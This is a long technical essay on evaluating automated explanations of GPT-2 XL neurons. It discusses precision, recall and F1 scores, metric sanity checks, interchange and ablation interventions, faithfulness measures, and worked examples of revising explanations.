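Against a standard of 90% for both precision and recall, at least 29% of the sample failed on precision, because the average precision would have been above 0.64 if more than 71% of the explanations had reached 0.9. By the same reasoning, at least 44% failed on recall. The true shares are probably higher, because these minimums assume that every failing explanation scored exactly zero.

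"Many high-scoring explanations fail" is a fair summary of the audit if "fail" means falling short of a strict standard on these test strings. Vague wording probably didn't cause these failures, since the researchers discarded ambiguous sentences. The audit supports the claim better for precision than for recall, because recall depends heavily on which strings are in the test.

### Recall depends on the test set

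Suppose a color neuron activates on 13 of 20 color words. The tester then adds strings from outside the concept set that also activate it. The neuron stays the same, but its scores change with the number of outside strings:

| Outside strings that activate the neuron | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| 13 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
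| 40 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.36 |

Precision is calculated without the outside strings. Adding strings that don't activate the neuron, such as "pizza", changes none of the three scores, even though the explanation's prediction is correct for each one.

The scores in the row with 13 outside strings are almost the same as the audit's averages. A tester who searched the corpus longer and kept every activating string could have reported a much lower recall for the same explanations. Recall is therefore comparable only between explanations tested with the same sampling rule.

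The scores also depend on whether the tester merges the generated and corpus sentences. In the audit's printed example for "color-related words", five of the 20 activating words from the corpus are colors, so recall on those words alone is 0.25. Adding the 13 active color words from the invented example would raise recall to 18 out of 33, or 0.55. Precision would rise from 0.65 to 0.72, because the corpus search selects only words that activate the neuron. Huang and colleagues define both measures on a single set of inputs. They requested 20 concept strings per explanation from GPT-3.5 but do not say how many strings the corpus search contributed.

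A reader comparing these figures with other papers also has to check the names, which are swapped in papers that treat the neuron as a detector of the concept:

| What it measures | Name in the audit | Name if the neuron is the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Share of concept strings that activate the neuron | Precision | Recall, or sensitivity |
| Share of activating strings that contain the concept | Recall | Precision |

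*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* gives an example from 2015, when Bolei Zhou and coauthors asked people whether the images that most activated a unit matched its label. They called the result precision, but it corresponds to recall in the audit. Swapping the two names does not change F1.

### Why random pairings scored zero

As a baseline, Huang and colleagues paired explanations with randomly chosen neurons from a given layer. The mean F1 was 0.00, so GPT-4's explanations clearly contain information about the neurons they describe.

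A score this low also means that the random neurons were almost always silent. If a neuron is active on a fraction *p* of all strings, whatever they mean, and a fraction *π* of the test strings belong to the concept set, its F1 is roughly

$$F_1\approx\frac{2p\pi}{\pi+p}$$

For small *p*, this is close to 2*p*, so a mean rounds to 0.00 only if the neurons are active on fewer than about one string in 400. Neurons active on 5% of strings would score about 0.09 in a test where half the strings belong to the concept set.

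The baseline of zero thus depends on the activation threshold and on which neurons were available for the random draw. If some of those neurons had been active more often, or if the threshold had been lower, the baseline would have been higher. Random pairings are also a weak comparison, since an explanation only has to be slightly related to its neuron to score above zero. A harder comparison would pair a neuron that responds to days of the week with an explanation such as "months of the year".

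### One neuron, or sixteen with a probe

The researchers also tested whether groups of neurons match an explanation better than one neuron does. They trained linear probes on additional sentences. A linear probe multiplies each neuron's activation by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant, and predicts that the concept is present if the total is above zero. For each explanation, they chose the neurons whose explanations were closest to it in meaning and compared them with the same number of random neurons.

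| Neurons used | F1, chosen by explanation | F1, chosen at random | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1, without a probe | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| 1, with a probe | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| 2, with a probe | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| 4, with a probe | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| 16, with a probe | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.04 |

With one neuron, the probe can do little more than move the threshold away from zero or treat low activations as the sign of the concept. Using the probe raised F1 by only 0.04, so the choice of zero probably isn't the main cause of the errors. The probes were trained to capture as much information about the concept as possible, not to maximize F1, so a threshold chosen for F1 might do slightly better.

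The gap between the two columns shrinks because the random neurons improve much faster. Huang and colleagues suggest that the smaller groups already contained most of the neurons relevant to the concept, so adding more helped little. Alternatively, information about the concept may be spread thinly over the whole layer, so that a probe can collect enough of it from any 16 neurons. Either way, an F1 of 0.73 for 16 neurons is weak evidence that their explanations are right, because 16 neurons with unrelated explanations do nearly as well.

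The probe scores also lack an important comparison. A probe that always predicts the concept, whatever the text, has a precision of 1 and a recall equal to *π*, the share of concept strings in the test. Its F1 is

$$F_1=\frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

Always predicting the concept scores 0.29 if 17% of the strings belong to the concept set and 0.67 if half of them do. The audit does not report the share. If the test sets contained only concept strings and strings that activate the neuron, the average precision and recall would imply a share of about 61%. Always predicting the concept would then score 0.76, more than the probes scored on 16 neurons. This estimate is rough, and the probes' test sets may have had a different share of concept strings. Publishing this rule's score beside the others, as Chen recommends, would remove the doubt.

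### No link with the simulation score above 0.8

Among the 300 explanations, the correlation between F1 and the simulation score was −0.1. For a sample this size, the 95% interval runs from about −0.21 to 0.01, so the data are compatible with no relationship. Within this group, choosing the explanation with the higher simulation score would not have improved test results.

But the correlation covers only scores between 0.8 and 1. When a sample contains a narrow slice of one variable, its correlation with another variable shrinks. If the relationship is a straight line with constant scatter, the correlation in the sample is

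$$r_{\text{sample}}=\frac{\rho k}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2+\rho^2k^2}}$$

Here *ρ* is the correlation across all neurons, and *k* is the standard deviation of the scores in the sample divided by their standard deviation across all neurons. If *ρ* were 0.5 and *k* were 0.25, the correlation in the sample would be only 0.14. Noise in both measures would reduce it further, because each F1 is calculated from a limited set of strings and each simulation score from ten excerpts.

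The observed value is lower still, which is weak evidence against a strong straight-line relationship. F1 could also rise steeply between simulation scores of 0 and 0.6 and then level off, in which case the audit covered only the flat part. A tester could check this by running the same tests on neurons spread evenly over the whole range of scores. Until then, it is unknown whether an explanation that scores 0.9 is usually better than one that scores 0.2, although it would be surprising if it weren't.

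### Sanity checks on the metrics

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* examines whether metrics like these can distinguish a correct explanation from a distorted one. The researchers started with units whose correct concept was known or could be estimated from labeled data. In the missing labels test, they deleted each positive label with probability one half to imitate an explanation that is too specific. In the extra labels test, they labeled random inputs as positive until the number of positive labels doubled, to imitate an explanation that is too generic.

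A good metric should give the distorted labels a lower score than the original ones. The researchers counted how many units' scores fell by more than 0.001 in eight settings with image and language models. They also simulated units that match their concept perfectly, with concepts present in anywhere from half of the inputs to one in 10,000. A metric passed if it detected the change more than 90% of the time in both tests, for both the real and the simulated units. The table gives the averages for the real units, with precision and recall as the audit defines them.

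| Metric | Score falls with missing labels | Score falls with extra labels | Passes |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | no |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | no |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | yes |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | yes |
| Correlation, half of the inputs from the top activations | 87.8% | 60.3% | no |
| Difference in mean activation | 59.8% | 99.3% | no |

Five of the 18 metrics passed: F1, ordinary correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, and intersection over union, which is *T*/(*C* + *A* − *T*) in the notation above. Intersection over union always ranks explanations in the same order as F1. Cosine similarity has a weakness that the tests didn't detect. When the researchers added 1 to every activation in one image model, the metric almost completely lost its ability to identify the right explanations.

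Most of the failures came from rare concepts. Suppose a unit is active on one input in 1,000 and its explanation covers exactly those inputs. Deleting half of the positive labels lowers ordinary accuracy from 1 to 0.9995, because nearly all inputs are still correctly labeled as lacking the concept. F1 drops from 1 to 0.67 however rare the concept is.

F1 did worse than its average suggests on the output units of an image model trained to recognize places, where it fell for only 56.8% of the units when labels were missing. On GPT-2 XL, it fell for 97.9% of the units with missing labels and 100% with extra ones. But these were units in the model's output layer, not the feed-forward neurons that GPT-4 explained. Each output unit predicts a particular token, so the correct concept was known in advance.

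The results support reporting insertion and removal tests together, because precision alone doesn't show when an explanation is too narrow and recall alone doesn't show when it is too broad. Scores based on the difference in average activation between texts with and without the concept have the same limitation as precision. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* explains why researchers who generate their test texts tend to use such scores anyway. They usually count every control text as lacking the concept, although some contain it. The scores change little when labels are missing, which is convenient in this situation but is also why they don't expose narrow explanations. The paper names the audit's design as one possible remedy, since it measures precision on generated sentences and recall on existing text labeled by a language model.

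Passing the two tests is a minimum requirement for a metric, and whether it passes can depend on how the tester samples the inputs. Correlation passes on a fair sample but fails when half of the inputs come from the top activations, as in OpenAI's scoring. The paper suggests that such sampling makes correlation behave more like recall, so that explanations that are too broad can still score well, and that this is why Huang and colleagues found low F1 scores for explanations with high simulation scores.

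This fits the audit's Type I errors but not its Type II errors. If the simulation score behaved like recall, the best-scoring explanations should have had high recall, but their average recall was 0.50. A likely reason is that OpenAI's top excerpts contain a neuron's strongest activations, while the audit's corpus search counted any activation above zero. An explanation can describe the strongest activations well and still miss most of the weaker ones.

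### The search for a replication

No published study appears to have repeated the audit on OpenAI's explanations of GPT-2 XL. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, a survey by Feldhus and Kopf (2025), lists how researchers have evaluated automatic descriptions of the parts of language models. Eleven of the listed studies used the correlation between simulated and real activations, and one used F1. Lee and colleagues wrote new explanations for GPT-2 XL neurons, including the 20 with the highest simulation scores in each layer. According to the survey, they evaluated these explanations by simulation, similarity of meaning and human judgment, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the audit.

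The closest available test is in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025). The PRISM method gives each neuron five descriptions instead of one. It collects 1,000 excerpts with high average activation, sorts them into five groups by meaning, and has Gemini 1.5 Pro describe each group. The researchers then generated texts for each description and compared the neuron's activations on those texts and on control texts. They tested neurons from an early, a middle and a late layer of GPT-2 XL.

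The audit's main measure, the AUC, is the share of text pairs in which the text with the concept activates the neuron more strongly, so 0.5 is chance level. As a check, the audit repeated the test with descriptions taken from other neurons.

| Descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons | AUC, average of the five | AUC, best of the five |
|---|---:|---:|
| The neuron's own | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Taken at random from other neurons | 0.52 | 0.65 |

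The average description was only slightly better than a random one. The best of the five did considerably better, but part of that gain comes from selection, since picking the best of five random descriptions also raised the AUC from 0.52 to 0.65. These figures are not comparable with the audit's precision or F1, because the descriptions are different, the neurons were not selected for high simulation scores, and an AUC needs no threshold. Still, the figures suggest that a description of a GPT-2 XL neuron often predicts the neuron's response to new text poorly, even when a newer model wrote the description.

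*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* also gives an example of what a single explanation can miss. OpenAI had marked neuron 3815 in layer 47 as possibly having only one meaning. PRISM's descriptions include quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles. The method may exaggerate the variety, because it always makes five groups and selects 512-token excerpts by their average activation. But if the neuron does respond to all three, an explanation that named only the first would produce Type II errors on the other two.

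## Scoring explanations by intervening on the neurons

The tests described so far change the text and measure the neuron's activation. Huang and colleagues also proposed an intervention mode, which keeps the text fixed, changes the activation and measures the effect on GPT-2's output. A model can encode a concept in a neuron without using that information, so an explanation that passes every insertion and removal test can still fail in this mode.

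### Giving one run an activation from another

The intervention mode treats an explanation such as "years" as a claim that the neuron is a causal mediator, meaning that information about the year must pass through it to get from the text to the model's answer. Testing this requires a task whose answer depends on the concept. The model must also solve the task perfectly, because otherwise a wrong answer could come from a weak model rather than a wrong explanation.

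Huang and colleagues illustrate the method with the prompt "The year after Y is", where Y is a year and the right answer is the next one. An interchange intervention on this prompt has four steps (the activations are invented):

1. Run GPT-2 on the source text, "The year after 2000 is". It answers 2001, and the neuron's activation at "2000" is 6.2.
2. Run GPT-2 on the base text, "The year after 2023 is". It answers 2024, and the neuron's activation at "2023" is 0.1.
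3. Run the base text again, but replace 0.1 with 6.2 as soon as the neuron has produced it. The later layers then work with the new value, and nothing else changes.
4. Read the answer.

If the neuron carries the year, GPT-2 should now answer 2001, although the text still says 2023. In symbols, the claim is that for every base text *b* and source text *s*,

$$f\big(b;\; a \leftarrow a(s)\big) = f(s)$$

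where *f*(*s*) is the answer to the source text, and the left side is the answer to the base text while neuron *a* has its value from the source text.

| Answer after the swap | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| 2001 | The neuron carries the year in a form that the model uses |
| 2024 | This neuron's value does not decide the answer |
| Something else, such as 1987 | The neuron affects the answer, but not as the explanation predicts |

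The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of text pairs in which the answer after the swap matches the source text's. It counts a swap as a failure whether the answer stays the same or changes to something else, so an IIA of zero doesn't distinguish a neuron without influence from one that disrupts the answer.

A swap can also succeed by chance, because a swap that changes nothing still counts as a success when the base and source texts have the same right answer. With random pairs and equally common answers, this happens in half of the pairs when the answer is "he" or "she", in one of seven when it is a day of the week, and in one of 30 when it is one of 30 capitals. Huang and colleagues paired their texts at random and don't say whether they removed pairs with matching answers. Comparing the IIA of different neurons on the same task is therefore safer than comparing IIAs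 across tasks.

### From one neuron to a share of a layer

Many neurons in GPT-2 XL have similar explanations, so Huang and colleagues also tested groups of neurons. They merged explanations such as "numbers, particularly two-digit numbers" and "numerical values related to quantity" into a single concept and swapped the activations of many neurons at once.

They ranked the neurons by how confidently the explanation method assigns the concept to each one. IIA@K is the IIA after swapping the top K percent. In a GPT-2 XL layer of 6,400 neurons, K = 1 means 64 neurons and K = 25 means 1,600. They used seven values of K from 1 to 100. At K = 100, every ranking selects the whole layer, so rankings can produce different scores only at lower values.

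IIA@K requires only a ranking of neurons, so it can compare any two ways of choosing them. Huang and colleagues compared GPT-4's explanations with random selection and with a method they call token-activation correlation, which ranks neurons higher if they are highly active on the concept's tokens in the test texts and much less active on the other tokens.

### Six concepts, two tasks each

The tests used six concepts, which together cover about 80,000 of OpenAI's explanations, or 27%. Huang and colleagues adapted the tasks from existing tests of grammar and factual knowledge. The prompt about years illustrates the method but wasn't used in the tests.

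| Concept | Share of explanations | Tasks |
|---|---:|---|
| Numbers | 13% | Convert miles to kilometers; compare two years |
| Verbs | 9% | Put a verb into the past tense; tell transitive from intransitive verbs |
| Locations | 4% | Name a country's capital; name the city of a landmark |
| Names of people | 1% | Choose "he" or "she"; complete a fact about someone's office |
| Time expressions | 0.3% | Choose a verb's tense; name the next day |
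| Plural inflection | 0.1% | Match a verb to its subject; match a pronoun to its noun |

In one task, GPT-2 continues "The capital of Canada is" with "Ottawa". Each concept has two tasks because neurons with the same vague explanation may do different things. A neuron in the first layer might detect a number, while one in a middle layer might compare two numbers, and GPT-4 could describe both as "numerical values".

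For each task, the researchers took at least 30 strings from the concept set, checked that GPT-2 XL predicted the right next token for all of them, and formed 256 random pairs of base and source texts. With that many pairs, the 95% margin of error for an IIA is up to about six percentage points, and probably more because the pairs reuse the same strings, so small differences between two rankings may be due to chance.

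In layers 1 to 24, the researchers replaced the activations at the tokens of the concept string, such as "Canada". In later layers, they replaced them at the last token of the prompt, where GPT-2 predicts the answer. By then, GPT-2 has probably already moved the relevant information from "Canada" to the last token, so replacing an activation at "Canada" would be too late to affect the answer.

Trying every token and reporting the best result would have taken more computation, and the best of many attempts can look good by chance. Fixing the token position beforehand avoids both problems, but the test can then miss a neuron that acts elsewhere in the prompt.

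### Close to random, except on numbers

On most tasks, the neurons chosen using GPT-4's explanations affected the answers about as much as random neurons did. The exception was numbers, where GPT-4's ranking did better than chance. On every concept, including numbers, it did much worse than token-activation correlation.

Huang and colleagues found no task in which intervening on a single neuron changed the model's behavior as the explanation predicted. The effect grew as they swapped more neurons, and swapping all of them changed the answers on every task. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the highest token-activation correlation accounted for 80% of the effect. In the middle and later layers, swaps worked only when they covered several consecutive layers.

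The experiment tests a different set of explanations from the audit of 300. Its 80,000 explanations come from the whole release, in which only about 1,700 have a simulation score of 0.8 or more, so at least 97% of the explanations used for the six concepts scored lower. Explanations with higher scores rank first, but even K = 1 selects 3,072 neurons across the 48 layers, which is more than the number of explanations in the release that score 0.8 or more. The result shows that GPT-4's explanations, taken in bulk, are a poor guide to the neurons that GPT-2 uses. It is much weaker evidence about an individual explanation with a score of 0.9.

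The rarer concepts also had too few explanations to fill their groups. Time expressions account for 0.3% of the explanations, or about 19 neurons in an average layer, and plural inflection accounts for about six neurons. Since K = 1 selects 64 neurons, most of the neurons in those groups must have had explanations about something else. Even if every explanation about time were right, the time group might do little better than a random one.

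A shortage of explanations can't account for the whole result. GPT-4 beat chance only on numbers, the concept with the most explanations, at about 830 neurons per layer. Its ranking failed on verbs and locations even though they have about 580 and 260 neurons per layer, which is more than enough for K = 1.

The comparison with token-activation correlation is somewhat unfair to GPT-4, because that ranking used activations on the test texts themselves. But the ranking used only activations, not the model's output, and still did better than chance, so activations do help find the neurons that matter. The problem therefore seems to lie more in the accuracy of GPT-4's explanations than in the idea of finding important neurons by what activates them. Huang and colleagues were not surprised by the result, given the low precision and recall they had already measured.

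### What a failed swap counts against

Bills and colleagues claimed only to explain a neuron's activation as a function of the input text, and they listed the neuron's downstream effects among the things their method leaves out. If the explanation "locations" correctly predicts a neuron's activations, it remains correct even when a swap leaves GPT-2's answer at "Ottawa". *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) similarly argues that intervention methods in general mainly identify the inputs or neurons a model relies on, and do not evaluate whether a description fits the neuron.

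Huang and colleagues reply by asking what people want explanations for. Someone who wants to correct what a model says about capitals has to know which neurons to change. Using GPT-4's explanations to find them would work about as well as picking neurons at random. Atkinson and Feucht agree that predicting activations isn't enough, and they also apply the criticism to other automated methods.

Both sides can be right because they are talking about different claims. The swaps don't refute the claim that this neuron activates on locations, but they count against inferring that changing the neuron will change what the model says about locations. OpenAI didn't make that inference, though a reader who finds a neuron labeled "locations" easily could. The first claim is enough for a monitor that only has to flag a topic, while editing a model depends on the second.

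According to Huang and colleagues, one task where the swap works is strong evidence for an explanation. A task where it fails only reduces confidence, since the neuron may matter for some other task. Two tasks are few for a concept as broad as verbs, which appear in almost every sentence.

### A perfect detector can fail the swap

Swapping activations between two members of the same concept set can also fail a correct explanation. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on every year and 0 on everything else, so "years" is a perfect explanation. Running 2023 with the value from 2000 replaces 5 with 5, and the answer stays at 2024. The explanation fails the test no matter how much GPT-2 relies on the neuron to recognize that the word is a year. To pass, the neuron would need different activations on 2000 and 2023, which the explanation does not require.

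The audit's definition also allows strings from outside the concept set, such as "college" in place of the year, but in the experiments the researchers filled each template with strings from that set. A swap between "college" and "2000" would test whether the model uses the neuron to recognize years. The tester would have to score the answer differently, for instance by whether GPT-2 continues with a year at all, because "The year after college is" has no single right answer.

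This problem affects groups of neurons less, so the design is fairer to groups than to single neurons. If one number neuron responds most to small numbers and another to prices, their activations together can narrow down the number even though neither could do so alone.

A neuron in a newer model shows how the two kinds of influence can differ. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) used prompts that mention a city and ask for the capital of its state. For example, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. One neuron was described as 'the phrase "is" when referring to state capitals'. By scaling its activation by factors between 0 and 2, the researchers could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state in a majority of the examples.

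This single neuron clearly changes the model's behavior in an interpretable way, but it would probably still fail an interchange test on capitals. It seems to help the model answer with a capital instead of a state, so its activation may be about the same for Texas and Ohio. In that case, swapping the two activations would not turn "Austin" into "Columbus".

The researchers chose this neuron because it had the strongest estimated effect on the output in a cluster of related neurons, so the example doesn't show that such neurons are common. Huang and colleagues instead started from explanations and then looked for effects.

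### Redundancy and the right unit of analysis

Swapping a neuron that carries the year could still leave GPT-2's answer unchanged if other neurons carry the year too. Suppose ten neurons each add one point to the year they represent, and GPT-2 answers with the year that has more points. Swapping one neuron leaves the original answer ahead by nine points to one. Swapping five produces a tie, and swapping six changes the answer. All ten neurons contribute equally, but each has an IIA of zero when tested alone.

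This is partly because the IIA depends only on the model's top answer, so it misses a swap that raises the probability of 2001 from 1% to 20% without making it the most likely token. The statement that no single neuron changed the model's behavior is therefore compatible with many neurons having small effects. Reporting the change in probability alongside the IIA would reveal any partial effects.

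For a group of neurons, the opposite question is how many of them are necessary. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) discusses an essay by Goodfire, an interpretability company, in which intervening on 18 neurons changed a model's answer. It raises the question of whether 17 neurons, or a completely different set of four, would have been enough. Earlier work on small networks with toy tasks had already shown that a network can have more than one mechanistic explanation.

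In the paper's experiments on pre-trained language models, twelve neurons chosen by measuring the effect of setting them to zero passed the usual comparison with random neurons. This shows that the twelve matter more than a typical group, but not that all twelve are needed or that no other group would work.

The same caution applies to the audit's first-layer result. The 20% of neurons that account for 80% of the effect number 1,280, and some of them may contribute nothing. A tester could put the neurons back one at a time to see which ones the effect depends on, then search the rest of the layer for a second group with the same effect. If neurons are redundant, putting back any one of them may make no difference, so the tester also has to put them back in pairs or larger sets.

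Huang and colleagues conclude that individual neurons are not the best unit for understanding the causal effects of representations. Concepts can spread over many neurons, and a polysemantic neuron mixes several concepts, so changing it affects all of them. They suggest also studying attention heads (the separate parts of an attention layer) and the residual stream (the vector that passes from block to block).

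Features from sparse autoencoders are another candidate. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, compared them with neurons by fuzzing, the test with marked tokens. The median accuracy was 0.76 for autoencoder features of the model Gemma 2 9B and 0.62 for its neurons, compared with 0.51 for random explanations. The researchers counted only the 32 most active neurons at each token, which favored the neurons. Fuzzing tests whether an explanation describes what activates a unit, but it doesn't test how the unit affects the rest of the model.

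Features have a drawback too, because they depend on the autoencoder as well as the model. Puri and colleagues cite research in which autoencoders varied considerably in the features they captured. The search that found the capital neuron above worked directly on neurons, without an autoencoder.

The audit's swaps are good evidence that, on these tasks, GPT-2 XL spreads a concept over many neurons. They are weaker evidence against neurons in general, because inaccurate explanations, redundancy, and swapping between members of one concept could each cause a failure, and the swaps don't separate them.

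### OpenAI's ablation score

Ablation scoring, the costlier alternative that OpenAI devised alongside correlation, also intervenes on the neuron. It puts GPT-4's simulated activations into GPT-2 and measures how far the predictions shift. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula:

$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{JSD}\big(m(x,\,n=s(x)),\;m(x)\big)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{JSD}\big(m(x,\,n=\mu),\;m(x)\big)\big]}$$

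Here *m*(*x*) is the model's probabilities for the next token throughout the text *x*. In the numerator, neuron *n* has its simulated activations *s*(*x*), and in the denominator it has its average activation *μ* at every token. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, averaged over the tokens of the text. It measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical.

If the average activation shifts the predictions by 0.010 and the simulated activations shift them by 0.002, the score is 0.8. A perfect simulation scores 1. The score is 0 if the simulation shifts the predictions as much as the constant average does, and negative if it shifts them more.

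The score differs from ordinary correlation in two ways. Errors count more where the neuron has a larger effect on GPT-2's predictions. The absolute size of the simulated activations also matters because they go into GPT-2, so the tester has to convert GPT-4's 0-to-10 predictions to the neuron's own scale.

OpenAI found that correlation was a reasonable proxy for this score, which takes more compute to calculate. But dividing by the effect of the average activation removes the information about how much the neuron matters. A neuron whose shifts are a thousand times smaller, at 0.000010 and 0.000002, has the same ablation score of 0.8. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* therefore goes too far when it describes OpenAI's finding as support for using correlation as a proxy for causal importance.

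The score also doesn't measure whether the neuron's effect has anything to do with the concept. If a neuron activated on locations but only affected punctuation, perfectly simulated activations would still score 1. OpenAI's finding is therefore consistent with the near-random IIAs in the audit, because an explanation can reproduce a neuron's activations well enough to preserve the output even if swapping that neuron never changes an answer.

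Later work has used ablation scores to compare explanation methods. For example, *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* reports that its explanations of vision neurons had ablation scores more than three times as high as those of earlier explanations.

### Judging the text that a changed model writes

Two later measures check whether the concept appears in text generated by the modified model. They don't need a task with one right answer, but they require another language model to judge the text.

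| Measure | What the tester changes | What the tester measures |
|---|---|---|
| IIA | Swaps in activations from another text | How often the answer becomes that text's answer |
| Ablation score | Swaps in activations simulated from the explanation | How well the model's predictions stay the same |
| Intervention score | Strengthens a feature while the model writes | How much easier it becomes to guess the description from the text |
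| Faithfulness | Multiplies an activation by factors from −50 to 50 | How much more often the concept appears in the text |

Paulo and colleagues developed the intervention score for autoencoder features. For each feature, they sampled 40 prompts and cut each off at the first token that activated the feature. They strengthened the feature from that token onward and had the model write up to eight more tokens. Another language model, Llama-3.1 8B, had already written a short description of the feature from ten of the prompts, based on which tokens became more likely. For example, if "4" and "10" became more likely, the description might be "numbers".

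The other 30 prompts served for scoring, with the same language model estimating how likely the description was, given the text:

$$S=\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z\mid \text{text with the change})-\log p(z\mid \text{text without it})\big]$$

where *z* is the description. If its probability is 0.02 after the changed text and 0.005 after the normal one, that pair contributes log 4, or about 1.39.

A strong enough change would make almost any feature look interpretable, because the model would write the same thing every time. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features at equal strength by adjusting the size of each change until it shifts the model's next-token probabilities by a fixed amount, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The IIA doesn't need this control because its replacement values are ones the neuron had on another text.

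In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, the descriptions scored higher than descriptions shuffled among the features, and features of the trained autoencoder scored higher than those of a randomly initialized one. Scores were also higher in later layers, probably because these are closer to the output. Features with poor input-based scores tended to have slightly better intervention scores. For example, one feature made the model write words related to reputation, although no simple description fit the text that activated it.

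Paulo and colleagues' results show that a unit with a low input-based score can still have a clear effect on the output, as one would expect from Huang and colleagues' distinction between encoding and use. The results don't show that OpenAI's explanations would have passed, because Paulo and colleagues studied features instead of neurons and used different descriptions. They wrote new ones from the changes in the output, whereas Huang and colleagues tested descriptions of the input.

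Faithfulness, the measure by Puri and colleagues, tests a description of the input against the output. It belongs to the same framework as their clarity score for generated texts. They took 50 natural sentences, had the model continue each one for 30 tokens, and repeated this with the neuron's activations multiplied by −50, −10, −1, 0, 1, 10 and 50. GPT-4o mini then judged which continuations expressed the concept. The score is

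$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{\max(R_{\max}-R_0,\;0)}{1-R_0}$$

where *R*₀ is the share of continuations with the concept when the factor is 0, and *R*ₘₐₓ is the highest share for any factor. If the concept appears in one of 50 continuations at factor 0 and in six of 50 at the best factor, faithfulness is 0.10.

Average scores for neurons in four layers of Gemma-2-2b ranged from 0.009 to 0.025. These may overstate the effect, because each score is the best result from seven factors and chance can raise it. If a concept appeared independently in one of every 200 continuations, whatever the factor, the expected score would be about 0.015. The averages are close to what one would expect from neurons with no effect, which fits the audit, where no single neurons were found to change GPT-2's behavior.

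Autoencoder features for the same model averaged between 0.13 and 0.17 in the main comparison. Some of the gap between features and neurons must come from the strength of the intervention, so it is weaker evidence than it appears that features are better units. For neurons, the researchers multiplied the existing activation. A neuron that is nearly silent on a random sentence, at −0.02, reaches only 1 or −1 even with the most extreme factors. For features, they multiplied the highest activation in the whole dataset. If that was 6, the factor of 50 produced 300. Using equal strengths, as Paulo and colleagues do, would give a fairer comparison.

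Very strong changes to a neuron can also ruin the text. Puri and colleagues acknowledge that they don't check whether the continuations remain grammatical and meaningful, so a model that only repeats "belt" could receive a high score for the concept "belt". They also note that the measure misses neurons that suppress a concept. Most concepts are so rare in ordinary text that making them rarer would hardly change the count.

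The type of description also affected the scores. Puri and colleagues compared ordinary descriptions of autoencoder features, written from the texts that activate them, with lists of the ten tokens that each feature's output weights promote most. The lists better predicted what a feature would make the model write, with a faithfulness of 0.29 compared with 0.21 for the ordinary descriptions. However, they were worse for producing texts that activated the feature, with a clarity of 0.38 compared with 0.57.

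## Using failed tests to write better explanations

When an explanation fails a test, the texts it failed on often show how to repair it. The tester can narrow the explanation, widen it, split it into several or withdraw it, depending on which errors occurred and what they have in common.

### Matching the repair to the errors

| Pattern of errors | Repair | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Type I errors with something in common, few Type II errors | Narrow | "year 2000 and 2001" becomes "2000" |
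| Type II errors close to the concept, few Type I errors | Widen | "horse racing" becomes "racing" |
| Type II errors that form an unrelated concept | Split | "Socrates" becomes "Socrates" and "Los Angeles" |
| Both kinds, depending on the same condition | Narrow and widen | "days of the week" becomes "days and platforms after 'on'" |
| Both kinds, with no pattern | Withdraw | No explanation |

Narrowing an explanation can never raise its recall on a given test set, and widening it can never lower it, because the strings that activate the neuron stay the same while the concept set shrinks or grows. A tester who looks only at recall will therefore keep widening. Splitting has the same problem, since each added concept enlarges the set. Testers also need to measure precision separately for each part of a split explanation, because the combined precision can be high even when one part is wrong.

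To find where an explanation is too broad, the tester needs texts that resemble the activating ones but do not activate the neuron. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, use similarity search to find such sentences. They report that these sentences refute explanations of sparse-autoencoder features more effectively and expose biases in existing methods.

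A tester should withdraw an explanation when the only way to fix it is to list exceptions. "Colors except magenta, plus Hawaii and north" could fit every string in a test without helping to predict the neuron's activation on the next one. A tester may also have to drop a label because something simpler explains the activations. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* warns that features which seem to represent reasoning may respond to simple words or a writing style that often accompany it. Unless such a feature also activates on reasoning written with different words, the tester should replace the label "reasoning" with one that names the words or the style.

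### A worked revision

One explanation in the audit by Huang and colleagues is "the word 'most' and words related to comparison". The neuron was active on "for most people" and silent on "the most talented artist". Suppose a tester follows this up with 60 strings, each in its own sentence, and gets these invented results:

| Kind of string | Tested | Active |
|---|---:|---:|
| "Most" meaning the majority | 10 | 9 |
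| "Most" in a superlative | 10 | 1 |
| Other comparison words, such as "better" | 10 | 0 |
| Other words for part of a group, such as "many" and "some" | 10 | 8 |
| Unrelated words | 20 | 1 |

The original explanation covers the first three rows and makes 20 Type I errors, 19 of them on superlatives and other comparison words. Narrowing it to "'most' in the sense of the majority" leaves one Type I error. But ten of the 19 strings that activate the neuron are then outside the concept set, and eight of those are words such as "many". Widening the explanation to "words for an unspecified part of a group" includes these words but adds two Type I errors.

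| Explanation | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| "Most" and words related to comparison | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| "Most" in the sense of the majority | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Words for an unspecified part of a group | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| The same explanation, on new sentences | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.74 |

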